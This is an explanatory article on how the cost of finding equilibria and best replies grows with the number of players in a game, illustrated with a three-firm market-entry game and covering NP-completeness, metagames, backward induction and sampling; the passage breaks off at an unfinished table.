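# The exponential cost of searching strategy profiles in many-player games

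## Players, strategy profiles and best replies

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Economists apply it to markets and auctions, biologists to competition between animals, and computer scientists to network traffic. Much of the theory concerns what participants will do if each looks after their own interest. The computation needed to work this out for a particular game grows quickly with the number of participants. If each has two choices, ten participants can produce 1,024 combinations of choices, and thirty can produce more than a billion. Computational complexity, the branch of computer science that measures how the work of solving a problem increases with the problem's size, studies how much of this growth a clever method can avoid.

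The participants in a game are its *players*, who may be people, firms, states or programs. An *action* is one of the choices open to a player at a single decision, such as entering a market. A *strategy* is a full plan for one player, with an action for every situation in which that player may have to choose. When all players choose once and at the same time, each faces only one situation, so a strategy is a single action. When players move in turn, a strategy may specify several actions. For example, a firm that sees whether its rival enters a market before making its own decision needs a plan for both cases. It has two actions but four possible strategies, one of which is "if the rival enters, stay out; if the rival stays out, enter".

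A *strategy profile*, or *profile*, consists of one strategy for each player, so it determines the outcome apart from any luck in the game. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good the outcome is for one player; higher is better. *Equilibrium Computation in Normal Form Games*, a tutorial for computer scientists by Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown, defines a one-shot game using only a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every profile.

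### The three-firm entry game

In a simple example, three firms must each decide, at the same time, whether to enter a new market. A firm that stays out earns 0, and a firm that enters earns 5 − 2k, where k is the total number of entrants. A lone entrant earns 3, two entrants earn 1 each, and three entrants lose 1 each. A profile lists the firms' choices in order, with 1 for entering and 0 for staying out, so 110 means that firms 1 and 2 enter and firm 3 stays out. The game has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles.

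| Profile | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Firm 3 earns | Firms that would gain by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| 010 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 111 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the strategies of all the other players. Staying out always earns firm 1 a payoff of 0. Entering earns it 3 if neither rival enters, 1 if one does, and −1 if both do. Firm 1's best reply is therefore to enter if at most one rival enters and to stay out if both do. The same holds for firms 2 and 3 because the payoff rule treats the firms alike.

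A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The last column of the table marks the equilibria. When nobody enters, any firm could earn 3 by entering. When one firm enters, either of the others could join it and earn 1. When all three enter, any of them could avoid its loss by staying out. The three profiles with exactly two entrants, 110, 101 and 011, are the only equilibria. In each, an entrant earns 1 and would drop to 0 by leaving, while the firm outside earns 0 and would drop to −1 by entering.

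An equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. The firms together earn 3 when only one enters, but 2 at any of the three equilibria. A firm also can't decide what to do from a list of equilibria alone. If firms 1 and 2 play their parts in 110 and firm 3 plays its part in 011, all three enter and each loses 1. As Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown point out, an equilibrium strategy is sure to be the right choice only if the other players also follow that equilibrium.

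So far each firm has made a definite choice, which is a *pure strategy*. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with stated probabilities. When players use mixed strategies, they compare average payoffs. If firm 1's two rivals each toss a fair coin to decide whether to enter, the probability is 1/4 that neither enters, 1/2 that one enters, and 1/4 that both enter. Firm 1 then earns an average of 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/4 = 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so entering is its best reply to its rivals' mixed strategies.

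Mixed strategies matter because some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The loser would always have won by showing the other side, so no pure profile is an equilibrium. If both players show each side with probability one half, neither can do better by changing strategy. Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The entry game has an equilibrium in which all three firms randomise, in addition to its three pure equilibria.

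### Complete information and perfect information

A game has *complete information* when every player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs. It has *perfect information* when every player sees all earlier moves before choosing. People often confuse the two terms because they sound alike. Strictly, "complete information tree" means only that the players know the payoffs at the ends of the branches, but the phrase tends to make people think of chess, where players also see the board before they move.

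The entry game has complete information, since all three firms know the 5 − 2k rule, but not perfect information, since no firm sees what the others have chosen. A tree can still represent the game, with firm 1's two choices at the root, firm 2's below them, firm 3's below those, and eight end points. But firm 2 cannot tell which of its two positions in the tree it has reached, so it cannot enter in one and stay out in the other. If the firms announced their decisions in turn, the eight end points and their payoffs would stay the same, but firm 2 would have four strategies instead of two.

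EconPort's *The difference between Complete and Incomplete Information*, a handbook page for economics students, counts both chess and the prisoner's dilemma as games of complete information. Chess players see every move, while the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma each decide whether to confess without seeing the other's decision. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown describe one-shot games as "simultaneous, perfect-information interactions", where "complete" would be the stricter word. The opposite case can arise when firms publicly announce entry one after another but keep their own costs secret, so that every firm sees the moves but none knows all the payoffs.

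### Polynomial time, NP and NP-completeness

An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input. It is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^3, and *exponential* if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. Doubling n multiplies n^3 by eight, but adding one to n is enough to double 2^n. At n = 60, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish n^3 = 216,000 steps in under a millisecond but would need more than 36 years for 2^60 steps. If n is the number of players, ten more players would multiply those 36 years by 1,024.

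The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. By convention, complexity theorists treat these as the problems a computer can solve quickly, though the match is rough, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps would be useless. Whether an algorithm is polynomial also depends on how the input is written. A full payoff table for sixty firms has 2^60 rows, and an algorithm that reads it once takes time polynomial in the table's length. The rule "5 − 2k if you enter, 0 if you do not" fits on one line, and measured against the length of that line, the same algorithm takes exponential time.

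*NP*, as Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains it to general readers, contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who receives such a group can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs, but finding one is harder because there are far too many groups of 300 to try. Pure equilibria are similar when a short rule gives the payoffs. Checking a proposed profile of sixty firms takes sixty comparisons, one per firm, to see whether any firm would gain by switching, but those comparisons do not show where to look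 for such a profile.

A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three terms is true, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, whether or not its solutions are easy to check.

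Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside P. Quanta Magazine still listed P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026. Ten days earlier, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue, but these do not settle the original question. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two of the usual reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy, which seems too much to hope for. The post acknowledges that neither reason is a proof.

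NP-hardness is therefore strong evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the running time must be strictly exponential, and it became weaker still in October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many results had rested on this conjecture, which states that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so its running time is less than exponential but, as far as anyone knows, still more than polynomial.

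In practice the refutation changes little. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer's memory. The speed-up also doesn't extend to all of NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes, for example, that it doesn't improve on the roughly 2^n steps that the best algorithms still take for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Still, a hardness assumption that researchers had relied on since 1999 turned out to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

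### Three different tasks

"Solving" a game with many players can mean any of three computations, and their costs differ widely.

*Listing all profiles* means writing out every combination of choices, as the table above does for three firms. With two actions each, n players have 2^n profiles, and no algorithm can print 2^n lines in fewer than 2^n steps. This lower bound follows from counting alone, so it would hold even if P equaled NP.

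*Finding one player's best reply* means choosing the strategy with the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. A firm in the entry game that knows what its rivals will do compares only two payoffs, however many rivals there are. The work grows when the rivals' choices are uncertain, or when the player needs a best reply to every combination of them.

A profile of mutual best replies is an equilibrium. One way to find an equilibrium is to list every profile and test each in turn. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown call this easy for pure equilibria because they take the full payoff table as the input, and the table is already as long as the list. A short payoff rule can make the list unnecessary. If sixty firms faced the same 5 − 2k payoffs, the argument about two entrants would still hold and would identify all 1,770 pure equilibria among more than 10^18 profiles without a search.

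## Counting the tree of joint choices

The sixty-firm entry game has more than 10^18 profiles because each firm doubles the number. A tree with firm 1's decision at the root shows this doubling. The root's two branches lead to two copies of firm 2's decision, those lead to four copies of firm 3's, and so on. After n firms the tree has 2^n end points, or *leaves*, one for each profile. Above the leaves are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 decision points, so the whole tree has 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes. Each leaf has one payoff per firm, for a total of n × 2^n payoffs. With three firms there are 8 leaves, 7 decision points and 24 payoffs.

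| Players | Profiles (leaves) | Nodes in the tree | Payoff numbers | Time at a billion profiles a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 8 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 10,240 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 20,971,520 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 1.07 × 10^9 | 2.15 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^16 | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 2.31 × 10^18 | 6.9 × 10^19 | 36 years |

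Storage runs out before time does. At eight bytes per payoff, the payoffs for 20 players take up 168 megabytes, those for 30 players about 258 gigabytes, and those for 50 players about 450 million gigabytes. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more players in the same time.

If each player has m actions instead of two, every level of the tree multiplies the number of branches by m, so the tree has m^n leaves. Thirty players with three actions each have about 2 × 10^14 profiles, which would take 57 hours to visit, compared with one second when each player has two actions. If the players have different numbers of actions, the number of profiles is the product of those numbers. If the players repeat the game, each additional round attaches a copy of the one-round tree to every leaf, so T rounds give m^(nT) leaves. Three firms that decide every year for ten years whether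 to be in the market can produce 2^30 different histories, as many as thirty firms deciding once.

When each of n players chooses once between two actions, there are exactly 2^n strategy profiles. People often describe such problems as taking "roughly 2^n" steps, but that figure is too low if the algorithm must look at all n payoffs at each profile, and much too low if there are more actions or more rounds. It can also be too high, because some games end early on certain branches, and many profiles are equivalent when the players are interchangeable.

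### Strategies outnumber outcomes

All of these figures count outcomes. When players move in turn, the number of strategies grows far faster. If the three firms announce their decisions in turn, the tree still has eight leaves, but firm 1 has two strategies, firm 2 has four, and firm 3 has 2^4 = 16 because it needs an action for each of four positions. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011), a paper about a word-guessing game, states the general rule that a player with A actions in each of I distinguishable situations has A^I pure strategies. Player k in the turn-taking game can face 2^(k−1) situations and therefore has 2^(2^(k−1)) strategies.

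The number of strategy profiles is the product of the three firms' strategy counts, 2 × 4 × 16 = 128. For n firms, it is 2^(2^n − 1). The exponent is the number of decision points in the tree, because a profile specifies one of two branches at every decision point. A single run of the three-firm game passes through only three of the seven decision points. The choices at the other four don't affect the outcome, so 2^4 = 16 profiles lead to each leaf.

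Growth of this kind, with an exponential in the exponent, is *doubly exponential*. Six firms moving in turn have only 64 possible outcomes but 2^63 strategy profiles, and a computer checking a billion profiles a second would need 292 years to check them all. With ten firms there are 1,024 outcomes, and the number of profiles has 308 digits.

Part of this excess is redundant. If a player's own first move makes some later situation impossible, a plan for that situation has no effect, so strategies that differ only there are equivalent. Game theorists call what remains after merging them *reduced strategies*. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first five moves can run in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ways. A complete plan for the opening player's three moves covers every sequence that could precede them, and there are about 10^2175 such plans. Leaving out the situations that the player's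 own moves rule out reduces the number to 9 × 7^8 × 5^48, or about 2 × 10^41, which is still far too many to list. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for solving small games, notes that the number of reduced strategies in general still grows exponentially with the size of the tree. In the entry game there is nothing to merge, since each firm moves only once.

### Reply plans and Howard's metagames

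Firm 3 moves last, so it can react to what it has seen. A player who moves first, or at the same time as the others, can only consider what it would do if it knew their choices. A *reply plan* assigns the player an action for every combination of actions the others might take. With two actions each, the other n − 1 players have 2^(n−1) combinations, so every player has 2^(2^(n−1)) reply plans. With three firms, each has 16 plans, which gives 4,096 combinations of plans but only eight outcomes. With four firms, each has 256 plans, which gives more than four billion combinations but only 16 outcomes.

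If every player holds a reply plan at once, the plans may not determine a single outcome. Two players with two actions have four plans each: always take the first action, always take the second, copy the other player, or do the opposite. In 12 of the 16 pairs, exactly one outcome agrees with both plans. If one player copies while the other does the opposite, no outcome does, and the players would keep switching actions in response to each other forever. If both copy, or both do the opposite, two outcomes agree with the plans, which don't determine which one occurs. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an informal post on plans of this kind, illustrates the endless switching with matching pennies and gives the usual remedy of letting the players randomise.

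The game theorist Nigel Howard took a different approach in his theory of *metagames*, set out in a 1971 book, by letting one player at a time hold reply plans. His later chapter *'General' Metagames* defines the metagame kG as the game that would exist if player k in a game G chose a strategy knowing the strategies of all the others. Player k picks a reply plan, the others pick ordinary actions, and every combination leads to exactly one outcome. The number of reply plans grows quickly even with two players. In an example from Ille's *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (2013), a player with four actions facing a rival with four actions has 4^4 = 256 reply plans.

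A second layer of replies gives another player, j, a plan for responding to k's plans. Howard's best-known application was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each suspect does better by confessing no matter what the other does, although both prefer joint silence to joint confession. If suspect A has the four reply plans, joint confession is still the only equilibrium. When B stays silent, A does best with a plan that involves confessing in reply, and against any such plan B does better by confessing too.

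Now let suspect B choose a reply to each of A's four plans. Each reply is one of two actions, so B has 2^4 = 16 second-layer plans. One is to stay silent if A plans to copy B, and to confess otherwise. If B adopts this plan and A copies, both stay silent. Neither can gain by changing, because B would confess in response to any other plan of A's, and if B confessed to a copying A, A would confess too. Adding the second layer therefore makes joint silence an equilibrium of the larger game.

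Each added layer of reply plans brings another round of exponential growth. In the three-firm game, suppose firm 3 holds the 16 reply plans of the first layer. Firm 2, in the second layer, must respond to every combination of firm 1's two actions and those 16 plans, which makes 32 cases and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) plans. A third layer for firm 1 has 2^36 cases, and the number of its plans has nearly 21 billion digits. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) extends the second layer to random replies with stated probabilities, which makes the number of possible plans infinite.

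Howard proved that the outcomes these games make stable can be found without building the games. By his characterization theorem, as Ille explains it, an outcome can be stable for a player in some metagame unless that player has an action in the original game that guarantees a better outcome whatever the others do. The test needs only the eight original profiles of the entry game. The most a firm can guarantee itself is 0, by staying out, because entering risks a loss of 1. Every profile in which all the firms earn at least 0 therefore passes. Only 111 fails, because each firm loses 1 there and could guarantee itself 0 by staying out.

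So the metagames admit seven of the eight profiles, while Nash equilibrium admits three. They admit more because they count threats that the threatening firms might not want to carry out. Profile 100, with firm 1 alone in the market, passes because firm 2 would lose by entering if firms 1 and 3 were both in as well, though those two would then lose too. Fraser and Hipel's *Conflict Analysis*, a 1984 development of Howard's theory, is stricter about replies made in sequence and counts a punishing reply only if it immediately benefits the player who makes it. Profile 100 fails that test because once firm 2 has joined firm 1, no firm gains by switching, so nobody punishes the entry. Ille also concedes that even under Conflict Analysis, cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma rests on a demanding assumption. Both suspects must believe that each can anticipate the other's choice, that the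 other believes this too, and so on.

### Backward induction

When the firms move in turn and see every earlier move, *backward induction* can find an equilibrium without listing any plans. It starts with the last player to move, finds that player's best action at each position, and records the result. Then it goes back one level and repeats the process, treating the recorded results as known. In the three-firm game this takes seven comparisons.

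| Firm to move | Already decided | Earns by entering | Earns by staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 both in | −1 | 0 | stay out |
| 3 | only 1 in | 1 | 0 | enter |
| 3 | only 2 in | 1 | 0 | enter |
| 3 | neither in | 3 | 0 | enter |
| 2 | 1 in | 1, as firm 3 will stay out | 0 | enter |
| 2 | 1 out | 1, as firm 3 will enter too | 0 | enter |
| 1 | nothing | 1, as firm 2 will enter and firm 3 will not | 0 | enter |

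The first two firms to move enter and the third stays out. When the firms chose at the same time, all three profiles with two entrants were equilibria, and nothing in the game favoured one over another. With turns, the order of moves determines which two firms enter.

The calculation visits each of the tree's 15 nodes once and produces one of the 128 complete strategy profiles without examining the other 127. This works because the best action at a position depends only on what can happen after it. For example, firm 3's best action when both rivals have entered does not affect its best action when neither has. Firm 3's four positions therefore require four separate comparisons rather than a comparison of all 16 possible plans. With thirty firms, backward induction makes about a billion comparisons, while the number of strategy profiles has more than 323 million digits.

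Backward induction works in every finite game with perfect information. *Online Learning* (2019) credits Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work with the theorem that every such game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Backward induction constructs one but can miss others. Suppose firm 3 plans to enter no matter what, and firm 2 plans to enter only if firm 1 stays out. Firm 1 then enters, firm 2 stays out and firm 3 enters. No firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on firm 3's threat to enter a market that already holds two firms, and firm 3 would lose 1 by doing so. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because it requires firm 3 to choose well at all four of its positions, including those that play never reaches.

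The method requires every player to see the earlier moves. If firm 2 can't tell whether firm 1 has entered, it must make the same choice at both of its positions, so the two positions can't be solved separately. A tree with hidden moves can still be much easier to solve than its number of strategies suggests. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (Ferrando and Kohn, 2026) models one confrontation between a pitcher and a batter as a zero-sum game. For each pitch, the pitcher chooses among eight options, the batter decides whether to swing without seeing the choice, and chance determines the result. The model leaves out some foul balls, so the confrontation lasts at most six pitches.

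Every pitch that doesn't end the confrontation multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 8 × 2 × 2 = 32. Ferrando and Kohn use this to derive an upper bound of the order of 2^(32^6) on the number of batter strategies. The bound is loose because it ignores how often a pitch ends the confrontation. An exact count under the same rules gives 11,170,849 situations in which the batter must decide, so the number of strategies still has more than three million digits.

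They still compute exact equilibria, using the *sequence form*, a method Bernhard von Stengel introduced in the 1990s. It assigns a weight to each sequence of a player's own actions along the tree instead of a probability to each complete plan, and the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. They can shrink the calculation further because the chances in their model depend only on the current pitch, so the rest of the confrontation depends only on the current count of balls and strikes. There are twelve possible counts, and they work backwards through them, solving one small eight-by-two game at each.

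The sequence form requires *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they once knew or did. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, points out that without perfect recall, finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a single player, because the problem can encode 3-SAT. With perfect recall, a single player can find an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) notes that, even with many players, algorithms polynomial in the size of the tree can find a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over strategy profiles, from which a mediator draws one and tells each player their strategy. No player expects to gain by refusing in advance to take part.

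### Payoff tables and compact descriptions

All of these algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Whether that counts as fast depends on the length of the input. A payoff table for n players with two actions each contains n × 2^n numbers, so an algorithm that takes 2^n steps takes fewer steps than there are numbers in the table.

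Checking every profile for pure equilibrium takes little computation by this standard. Two profiles that differ only in one player's action need a single comparison of that player's payoffs, and an n-player game has n × 2^(n−1) such pairs, so the check takes half as many comparisons as the table has entries. For twenty players, that is about 10 million comparisons on a table of 21 million numbers, which takes a computer well under a second. For sixty players the check is infeasible, but so is writing down the table. Any payoff table that fits in a computer's memory is small enough to check this way, because the algorithm passes through it only once.

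The size of a game's description also depends on whether it is written as a tree or a table. Etessami observes that a payoff table can be rewritten as a tree of about the same size, but that the standard conversion from tree to table increases the size exponentially. The tree for six firms moving in turn has 64 leaves and 384 payoffs. A payoff table for the same game needs a row for each of its 2^63 strategy profiles, so even a fast algorithm for tables would take centuries.

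Hard questions arise when the input is short but the set of profiles is still exponential, as with the one-line rule for sixty firms. Studying such games in general requires a standard way of writing payoff rules. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses *circuit games*, in which each player has a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit takes the whole profile as a string of bits and outputs that player's payoff as a fraction. A player with two actions contributes one bit to the string, and a player with m actions contributes log2 m bits, rounded up, which is enough to number the actions.

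For the sixty-firm game, a circuit that counts the entrants and applies the 5 − 2k rule needs a few hundred gates. The format doesn't allow negative payoffs, but adding 115 to every payoff removes them without changing any firm's preferences. Together, the sixty circuits use a few tens of thousands of gates and replace a table with 7 × 10^19 entries.

Ahunbay and colleagues explain that researchers state hardness results for compact descriptions to exclude the trivial hardness that comes from an enormous payoff table. If a problem stays hard when the input is short, the difficulty comes from the game rather than the time it takes to read it. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is hard in this sense, since it is NP-complete for circuit games with any fixed number of actions per player, from two upwards. A proposed profile can be checked quickly by running each player's circuit once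 for every action that player could switch to, but it is hard to find a profile that passes the check. If the input were the same game's payoff table, the single pass through all pairs of profiles would answer the question in time proportional to the size of the input.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result for games described by circuits, and many games with compact descriptions are much easier. In the entry game, the equilibria follow directly from the payoff rule. Other descriptions are short because the game has structure, such as interchangeable players or payoffs that each depend on only a few neighbours, and an algorithm can sometimes exploit that structure.

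Most games have no short description in any format. If twenty players have two actions each and every payoff is either 0 or 1, the payoff table is a string of 20,971,520 bits, and every such string is a different game. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 descriptions shorter than a million bits, so they can cover only a tiny fraction of the 2^20,971,520 games. By the same reasoning, almost all of these games need descriptions nearly as long as the table.

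Fixing the number of actions also matters, because a short circuit can describe a single player who picks a sixty-digit binary number, such as a sealed bid, and so has 2^60 actions. Checking one proposed profile may mean searching through all of them for a better reply. The existence problem for such games belongs to a class that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP.

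## Computing one player's best reply

A player looking for a best reply takes the others' behaviour as given and compares only their own m actions. Computing the payoffs of these actions can be trivial or can take, as far as anyone knows, exponential time. The time depends on whether the others have fixed their actions, choose at random, or wait to see the player's move before choosing.

### When the others' actions are known

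A player who knows what everyone else will do can find a best reply with m payoff look-ups, one for each of the player's own actions. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown remark that choosing would be easy for such a player. If a circuit gives the payoffs in the entry game, a firm runs it twice, once for each action. Adding players makes the circuit's input longer but doesn't increase the number of runs.

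Checking all m actions is fast only if m is small, and a game with a short description can give one player exponentially many actions, as with sealed bids. In a *Boolean game*, each player controls several true-or-false variables and wins if their own target formula is true, but that formula may also contain other players' variables. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) treats these games as a short way of describing very large ones. Once the other players' variables are fixed, finding a winning action means finding a satisfying assignment for the rest of the formula, so finding a best reply is NP-hard even when the player knows exactly what the opponents will do.

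### When the others choose at random

Suppose instead that the other players randomise independently with known probabilities. The player now wants the highest *expected payoff*, the average over everything the others might do, weighted by probability. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, notes that a player who knows the opponent's probabilities always has a pure best reply, and the same holds against many opponents. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure actions earn, so it can't beat the best of them, and the player needs to check only the m pure actions.

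To compute the expected payoff of an action directly, a player multiplies the payoff under each combination of the others' actions by that combination's probability and adds the results. Suppose firm 2 enters with probability 0.5 and firm 3 with probability 0.8. If firm 1 enters, the four combinations contribute 3 × 0.1 (neither rival enters), 1 × 0.1 (only firm 2), 1 × 0.4 (only firm 3) and −1 × 0.4 (both), for a total of 0.4. Staying out earns 0, so firm 1 should enter. With n players and m actions each, the sum has m^(n−1) terms per action. For sixty firms with two actions each, that is 2^59 terms, which would take about 18 years to compute at a billion terms a second.

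Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown note that this problem is easy with a payoff table, because the table already has an entry for every term in the sum, but hard when circuits compute the payoffs. A small construction shows why the circuit version is hard by turning any logical formula with k variables into a game with k + 1 players. Every player except player 1 tosses a fair coin, and heads makes that player's variable true. Player 1 chooses between action A, which pays 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and action B, which always pays 1/2.

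All 2^k assignments are equally likely, so the expected payoff of A is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^k. A has a higher expected payoff than B exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Choosing the better action therefore requires deciding a question about 2^k assignments, even though the description of the game is hardly longer than the formula.

Computing the exact expected payoff of A is #P-hard because it amounts to counting satisfying assignments. *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. Choosing between A and B is PP-complete. *PP* (probabilistic polynomial time) contains the yes-or-no problems of deciding whether more than half of all candidates pass a quick test.

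Choosing the better action is nearly as hard as computing the count. If B's payoff is some fraction t instead of 1/2, knowing which action is better tells us whether the count exceeds t × 2^k. Each such comparison can halve the range of possible counts, so k + 1 comparisons are enough to find the exact count.

PP problems are also at least as hard as NP problems. Suppose we add another player who flips a coin, and heads gives A a payoff of 1 whatever the formula's value. Heads alone then gives A a payoff of 1 in half of all cases, so A beats B exactly when the formula has at least one satisfying assignment. Counting appears to be harder still. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Toda's theorem reduces every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes built on top of NP, to #P. Nobody knows whether #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms.

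The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis help with some of these sums. Anthropic's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, and OpenAI's does so for clauses of any fixed length. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's version as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) for n variables, up to a polynomial factor. The exact expected payoff of action A can therefore be computed in less than exponential time if the formula behind it has clauses of fixed length. A payoff circuit can be rewritten as such a formula with one new variable per gate and the same number of solutions, so the saving extends to circuits with about as many gates as there are players. The saving disappears for much larger circuits and has no practical effect at sizes a computer could store.

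The VP ≠ VNP proofs that Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026 add an unconditional limit. For some games with short payoff rules, no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the exact expected payoff from the players' probabilities. A faster method that works on the binary digits of the numbers may still exist.

The difficulty grows when the player also has too many actions to list. In *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied games whose payoffs are computed by circuits, and Ianovski adapted one of their proofs to Boolean games. In his construction, player 1 can abstain for a fixed payoff or write out the full record of a computation, including the answer to a counting problem. Writing a record gives a higher payoff than abstaining only if the computation accepts and the count is right.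 The other players randomise so that a wrong count lowers player 1's payoff.

Confirming that abstaining is a best reply requires ruling out exponentially many records, and checking each one involves a #P problem. A computation of k steps needs a game with 4 + 6k players. Ianovski finds that with a fixed number of players, checking a mixed profile is only coNP-complete, so a "no" answer is easy to confirm. The profile lists every action with positive probability, so the average payoffs have polynomially many terms. The remaining difficulty is searching the player's own actions for a better one.

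### Games in which exact averages are easy

In the entry game, each rival that enters lowers an entrant's payoff by 2, so an entrant's expected payoff is 3 minus twice the sum of its rivals' entry probabilities. For two rivals with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, this gives 3 − 2 × 1.3 = 0.4, the same as the four-term sum. With sixty firms, the calculation requires adding 59 probabilities instead of 2^59 terms.

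A class of games has the *polynomial expectation property* if an algorithm can compute every player's exact expected payoff, at any mixed profile, in time polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and the length of the probabilities in bits. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden introduced the property in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. Their algorithms cover many kinds of game with short descriptions, and the reason the expected payoff is easy to compute varies by kind.

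In a *polymatrix game*, a player plays a separate two-player game against each opponent, using the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The expected total is the sum of n − 1 averages with m terms each. In a *graphical game*, each payoff depends only on a player's neighbours in a network. With ten neighbours and two actions each, the sum has 1,024 terms, however many players the network has. In congestion games, where a payoff depends on how many players use the same road or server, an algorithm can work with the number of users instead of their identities.

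Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether the polynomial expectation property still holds if each player in a polymatrix game receives the largest of the two-player payoffs instead of their sum. Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, proved that it does. Once the player's own action is fixed, the probability that every two-player payoff is at most t is the product of the separate probabilities, because the opponents randomise independently. At most (n − 1) × m values of t matter, and computing the product at each one gives the distribution of the maximum and hence its average.

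Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that the property holds for most classes of games with short descriptions, but not all. The coin-tossing game built from a formula can't have it unless #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms.

### Estimating the average by sampling

A player often needs only a nearly best action. They can find one by drawing the others' actions at random from the known probabilities many times, recording the payoff each of their own actions would have given in each draw, and comparing the averages.

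Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the chance that the average of N independent draws differs from the true expected payoff by e or more. That chance is at most 2 × exp(−2Ne^2). With m actions, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most m times as large. Setting 2m × exp(−2Ne^2) equal to d, the failure probability the player will accept, and solving for N gives

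N = ln(2m/d) / (2e^2)

draws for each action. The number of players does not appear in the formula. The actions can also share the same draws, because the bound does not require their averages to be independent of one another.

| Actions (m) | Error (e) | Failure probability (d) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
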